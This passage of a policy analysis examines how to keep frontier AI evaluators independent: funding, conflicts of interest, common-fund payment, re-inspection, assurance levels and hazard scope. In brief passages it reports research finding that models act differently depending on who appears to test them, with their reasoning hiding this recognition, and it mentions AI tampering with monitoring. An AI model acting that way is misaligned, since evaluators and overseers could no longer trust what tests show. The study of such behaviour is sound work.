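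Public funding does not guarantee evaluators access to models. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped cooperating, the British and American bodies would lose early access to new models, just as METR would. The EU's approach is stronger here because its power comes from law. Public funding also does not stop staff from moving between evaluators and developers, so separate rules are needed on shareholdings and future jobs.

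The new dependence is political, because a minister or president can replace the director, reduce the budget or delay a report. Governments also look to developers for investment, economic growth, software for public services and a military advantage over other countries. On the day it renamed its institute, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The same government now had reasons to want Claude both tested and used, although the agreement didn't require the institute to be lenient.

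Political pressure can distort an evaluator's findings in either direction. A developer that pays an evaluator normally wants it to suppress bad news, so readers can still trust the evaluator when it reports a hazard. But a government may dislike a particular developer and want to hear the worst about it. An evaluator under that pressure would resemble the hostile critic in the earlier worked example, whose alarms were much less reliable than an unbiased evaluator's. If readers think a testing centre favours some companies and wants to punish others, they have reason to doubt its good and bad news alike.

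A tight budget can weaken a state evaluator without anyone interfering in its findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a separate federal proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a government could make the requirement almost meaningless by hiring too few people. But the paper also argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That seems right if the government is willing to pay for it, because one well-staffed public body could evaluate so few companies.

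Legislators can reduce the political risk by giving the director a fixed term, setting the budget for several years and requiring the evaluator to publish its main conclusions by a set date. A president could still appoint a loyal director or apply pressure in other ways, but would have to do more of it in public. A publication deadline would be especially useful for CAISI, because failing to publish a report would then break the law, and Congress could pursue the breach.

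## How far do the lessons from other fields carry over to AI?

A legislature that wants to borrow a safeguard for AI could exclude people with industry ties, as the European food regulator EFSA does. It could also stop developers from choosing their evaluators and paying them directly, or have a second team repeat some of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment. Frontier AI differs from these fields in six ways. The table shows whether each difference strengthens or weakens the case for a safeguard by changing how much the safeguard matters or how hard it is to carry out.

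| Feature of frontier AI | Exclude people with ties | Separate payment from selection | Re-inspect the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Weakens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| Few qualified outsiders | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Little agreement on what to measure | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Secret evidence | Strengthens | Mixed | Mixed |
| Rapid change | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
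| Wrong verdicts that may never come to light | Strengthens | Strengthens | Strengthens |

### Six differences

Gujarat had hundreds of plants to audit, but there are only about five frontier developers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five developers paying equal shares would get 20 per cent of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. Paying the evaluator from a common fund would avoid this problem. Having so few developers also means that inspectors could cover all of them instead of a sample, but many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for one of them or hope to, because there are so few employers.

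*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate frontier AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that this pool overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. The shortage of qualified outsiders makes every safeguard harder to apply, because each needs additional qualified people, whether to replace an excluded expert, staff alternative evaluation bodies or form a second team. The shortage may not last, since independent product-testing laboratories multiplied once manufacturers needed them.

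Gujarat had a legal limit for soot and dust, but AI evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability and how to test for it. A model that answers questions about pathogens, for example, may be able to help build a weapon or may just know some microbiology. This disagreement leaves more room for judgement, which makes commercial ties more dangerous and gives a developer more reason to look for an evaluator with lenient methods. It also makes re-inspection less conclusive, because two honest teams can reach different answers.

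Most of the evidence in AI evaluation is secret, so outsiders can't check it and have to rely on the evaluator's honesty. That is a reason to exclude people with commercial ties and to change who pays for evaluations, but a new funder can't supply access that only the developer controls. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a supplier's approval, but it describes the position of most frontier evaluators well. A second team can still recheck secret evidence, as the Health Effects Institute's team did with Harvard's confidential data. However,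 giving a second team access to a frontier model is a bigger security risk, because a thief could use the model itself.

Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A thorough audit takes longer than that. Developers also change the software around a model between releases, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool, and a small change can make an earlier verdict misleading. Any safeguard that adds a search for experts without commercial ties, a round of bidding or a second inspection delays the verdict further.

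Investors eventually learn which bonds default, but we may never learn that an evaluator underestimated the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent if the first is right and about 60 per cent if the second is. Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence of which evaluator to trust, and a careless evaluator could keep its reputation. Near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face provide some evidence sooner, and everyday failures such as wrong medical advice are common enough to count.

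### Excluding people with ties

Rules as strict as EFSA's would probably exclude too many of the people who understand frontier models. EFSA has a two-year cooling-off period. In that time, a leading AI developer would release about a dozen models, and much of what a former employee knew about the company's systems would go out of date.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, while letting other team members own shares if they declare them. It would also let someone who had recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. This resembles the cancer agency IARC's use of invited specialists, and it keeps inside knowledge available without giving the former employee control of the verdict.

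The rule on shares is too narrow for such a small industry. A lead auditor who owned shares in OpenAI could still audit Anthropic, and a damaging report might raise the value of those shares. A ban on owning shares in any frontier developer would prevent this, although former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators withdraw if an immediate relative owns shares in the company being evaluated. They would bar evaluators from selling that company advice on fixing the faults they find, much as Sarbanes-Oxley limits what auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The rule might not cover other business ties, such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

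Excluding people with commercial ties before an audit starts does not prevent new ties from forming during it, and the contact with staff that an audit requires can make auditors less impartial. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it hard to criticise the company. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

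Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors after a set period. Only a few organisations are qualified, and each might need months to understand a developer's systems, so it would be easier to keep the same organisation and replace some of its assessors each year. This would limit friendships between assessors and developers' staff but would do little about beliefs that the whole field shares.

### Separating payment from selection

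In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund for AI assessments. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. The developers would set up the fund themselves through an industry body. This would be quick, but a developer that disliked a report could presumably stop contributing.

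Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would require companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation they were likely to need. A company with several families of models, frequent major changes or complex systems would pay more. Frontier developers would pay first, and businesses that use their models would contribute as the scheme grew. The main precedents are the fees that American public companies pay to support the board that oversees auditors, and the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the FDA's reviews.

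A fund administrator, with its own governance, would collect the money and divide it between five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations themselves.
- **A protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents and second opinions. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** covers training, reusable tests and grants that help new evaluators start.
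- **Public reporting** pays for summaries of findings across many evaluations.
- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, financial audits and the assignment of work.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan that named the version they would test, the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would reject bids from evaluators without the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. Its members would serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.

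The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, when it delivered its evidence and when it submitted its final assessment. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would not need to see the findings.

This design removes the developer's most direct ways of rewarding leniency, but it relies on a committee to choose the evaluator, whereas the Gujarat experiment used a lottery. Developers could try to influence the committee, and its members might favour evaluators they knew. Drawing lots among the qualified bidders would be safer, but it would not help much if very few qualified. If only three bodies could assess a model's biological risks, a developer that successfully objected to two of them would be left with the third.

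Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* very tentatively puts the cost of its most demanding audits at several million dollars a year, which is less than the smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's range. Access is harder to arrange. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an arbitrator could order a developer to hand over evidence, and an evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second power is especially valuable because it would prevent a developer from getting a clean report by withholding information. Without a law behind the arbitrator, however, a common fund might pay evaluators well but not get them access to the evidence they need.

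### Re-inspecting the evaluator's work

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The non-profit could ask a separate team with the same access to repeat an audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check a random selection of evaluations, along with those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

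A team repeating an AI evaluation would need the same version of the model, the same surrounding software, and the exact instructions and scoring rules that the first team used. The developer would have to keep a copy of every version it submitted for evaluation. Even then, the same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a small difference between the teams' results would not prove that either team was careless.

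An AI model may also change its behaviour when it recognises who is testing it. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The models' answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. The average effects were small, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the person. In Gujarat, the second team caught false readings partly by arriving without warning. If an AI model recognises both teams as testers, the second may confirm the first team's mistake.

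Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it can't tell that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects in Krywko that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Each is right about a different danger. Samples can show whether a model behaves as well in use as it did in the test, but only a deliberate experiment can reveal an ability that nobody has used yet.

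Re-inspection is easiest for automated tests, which a second team can rerun with little effort. The second team could check judgements by reading the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusion. An oversight body could also test the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among evaluators' routine work, as in forensic science. For AI, the test might be a model with a planted fault. This would show whether an evaluator could find and report a known kind of fault, but not whether it would recognise a new one.

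Of the three safeguards, re-inspection probably transfers best to AI's measurable hazards, because it works even when every available evaluator has some tie to the industry. With five developers, a second team could feasibly repeat one test in five, as in Gujarat, if the developers were required to let it in.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Evaluators use the word "audit" for anything from a few weeks of questions to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit could have detected. Higher levels require more access and more independence.

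| Level | Length and access | What it could miss | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out | Standard declarations of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of inner workings, samples of logs, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods and a range of clients | $1 million or more |
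| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and safety-related internal messages | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with monitoring | Someone other than the company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Government involvement is probably necessary | Several million dollars a year |

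In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that outside evaluators had achieved. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. METR's access at Anthropic already goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires.

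The levels would make it harder to read too much into an audit, as patients could with the CE mark on PIP implants. An auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing, it found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader who knew this was an AAL-1 finding would not take it as a judgment of the whole company.

The independence rules are weakest at AAL-1, the lowest level, where the auditor largely relies on what the company tells it. One reason is that strict rules there would exclude many of the few evaluators available. But a conflicted auditor can most easily overlook a problem when nobody expects it to look very hard. A developer will also want to advertise a favourable AAL-1 report, and many customers will notice the word "audited" but not the level of the audit.

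*Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors who work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could gain from more demand for audits. Their interest is a reason to check the paper's proposed minimum levels carefully. The weaknesses the paper lists at each level are more convincing, because they make audits harder to sell.

### The developers' case for choosing their own assessors

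The main frontier developers take a more cautious position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They say that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, and that developers should bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the minimum information they need. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more than this.

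The report describes three jobs for an assessor: confirming the developer's work by repeating tests or checking the reasoning, testing the model's safety with the assessor's own methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation, and a system card should not present it as an outside evaluation.

Security is the developers' best argument for limiting outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven categories of security risk from such access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the work ends. An evaluator with full access becomes another target for foreign spies. A small non-profit may be much easier to break into than a company that spends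 heavily on security, and a stolen model can be used without its safeguards.

A developer's staff know how its systems work, and few outsiders combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of biology or cyberattacks. If every minor release needed a full outside assessment, these specialists would spend much of their time on models that were far from dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum favors concentrating their effort on models that approach a danger threshold or rely on new safeguards. Repeated tests also take time and computing power, and in a field without technical standards, a compulsory test could measure the wrong thing.

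These are good reasons to limit access and set priorities, but they do not require the developer to choose the assessor or decide when to call one. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, match six kinds of access to the risks each creates and assign precautions to developers, evaluators or both. A government could require the same precautions of an evaluator it chose.

Letting developers decide when outside assessments happen can also leave errors undetected. If a developer's own tests wrongly show that a model is far from a danger threshold, the developer will see little need for an outside assessment that might find the error. A fixed rule, such as requiring outside assessment of every major new model and a few minor ones picked at random, would remove that weakness and keep most of the efficiency.

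### Which hazards should evaluators look for?

An impartial evaluator can still miss a hazard if someone else left it out of the assignment. Kalkar and colleagues argue that American laws and bills on AI evaluation concentrate too much on frontier developers and catastrophes. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of human control could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

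Many serious harms would never reach that threshold. A hiring tool could unfairly reject thousands of applicants without killing anyone. The model behind it might draft office emails too, a use that would hardly need outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore assess particular uses as well as models. For an AI tutor built on a frontier model, the evaluator would need to understand education, and schools and parents would learn how the tutor performed with pupils.

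The case for putting catastrophes first is that society can't learn from them by trial and error. Rejected job applicants can complain, sue or show a pattern in the figures, and the company can then correct its hiring tool, but nobody can correct a pandemic this way. The few evaluators who can test for such dangers are also hard to replace, while many more people could learn to test a hiring tool.

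A body with a broad scope could neglect catastrophic hazards. Everyday failures draw complaints and press coverage, and paying customers want them fixed. A body that answered to those customers could spend all its time on everyday failures and never examine a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Kalkar and colleagues do not reserve any of their fund's five accounts for a particular class of hazard, so the administrator would face this pressure whenever it assigned work.

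Each side's preferred scope also suits its expertise. METR and Apollo specialise in the behaviour of advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues' paper has four authors, two of whom organise an initiative that develops tests of AI in real-world use. It is harder to predict which scope a developer would prefer. It might favour a focus on catastrophic risks because most of its current products would pass, or on everyday ones because a finding of catastrophic risk could stop a release.

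The international network of AI safety institutes shows how control over testing can affect what is tested. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main tests, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. Kenya could add tests for hazards that mattered to its own population, but it may not have been able to repeat the tests after the other countries had finished.

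*Frontier AI Auditing* shows that one audit can cover both scopes. Its four risk categories are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. But including a category does not guarantee that it gets a fair share of the work. Kalkar and colleagues would let lawmakers decide which risks need outside evaluation, so that neither developers nor evaluators could leave out hazards they found inconvenient. Lawmakers could also give catastrophic and everyday hazards separate budgets and require a published reason for any transfer between them.

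Evaluating everyday harms could also make evaluations of catastrophic risks more trustworthy. An evaluator that predicts how often a medical chatbot will give dangerous advice can be proved wrong within months. A bad record on such predictions would be a strong reason not to rely on the evaluator when it clears a model of more serious risks, though a good record would not show that it could recognise a new biological threat.
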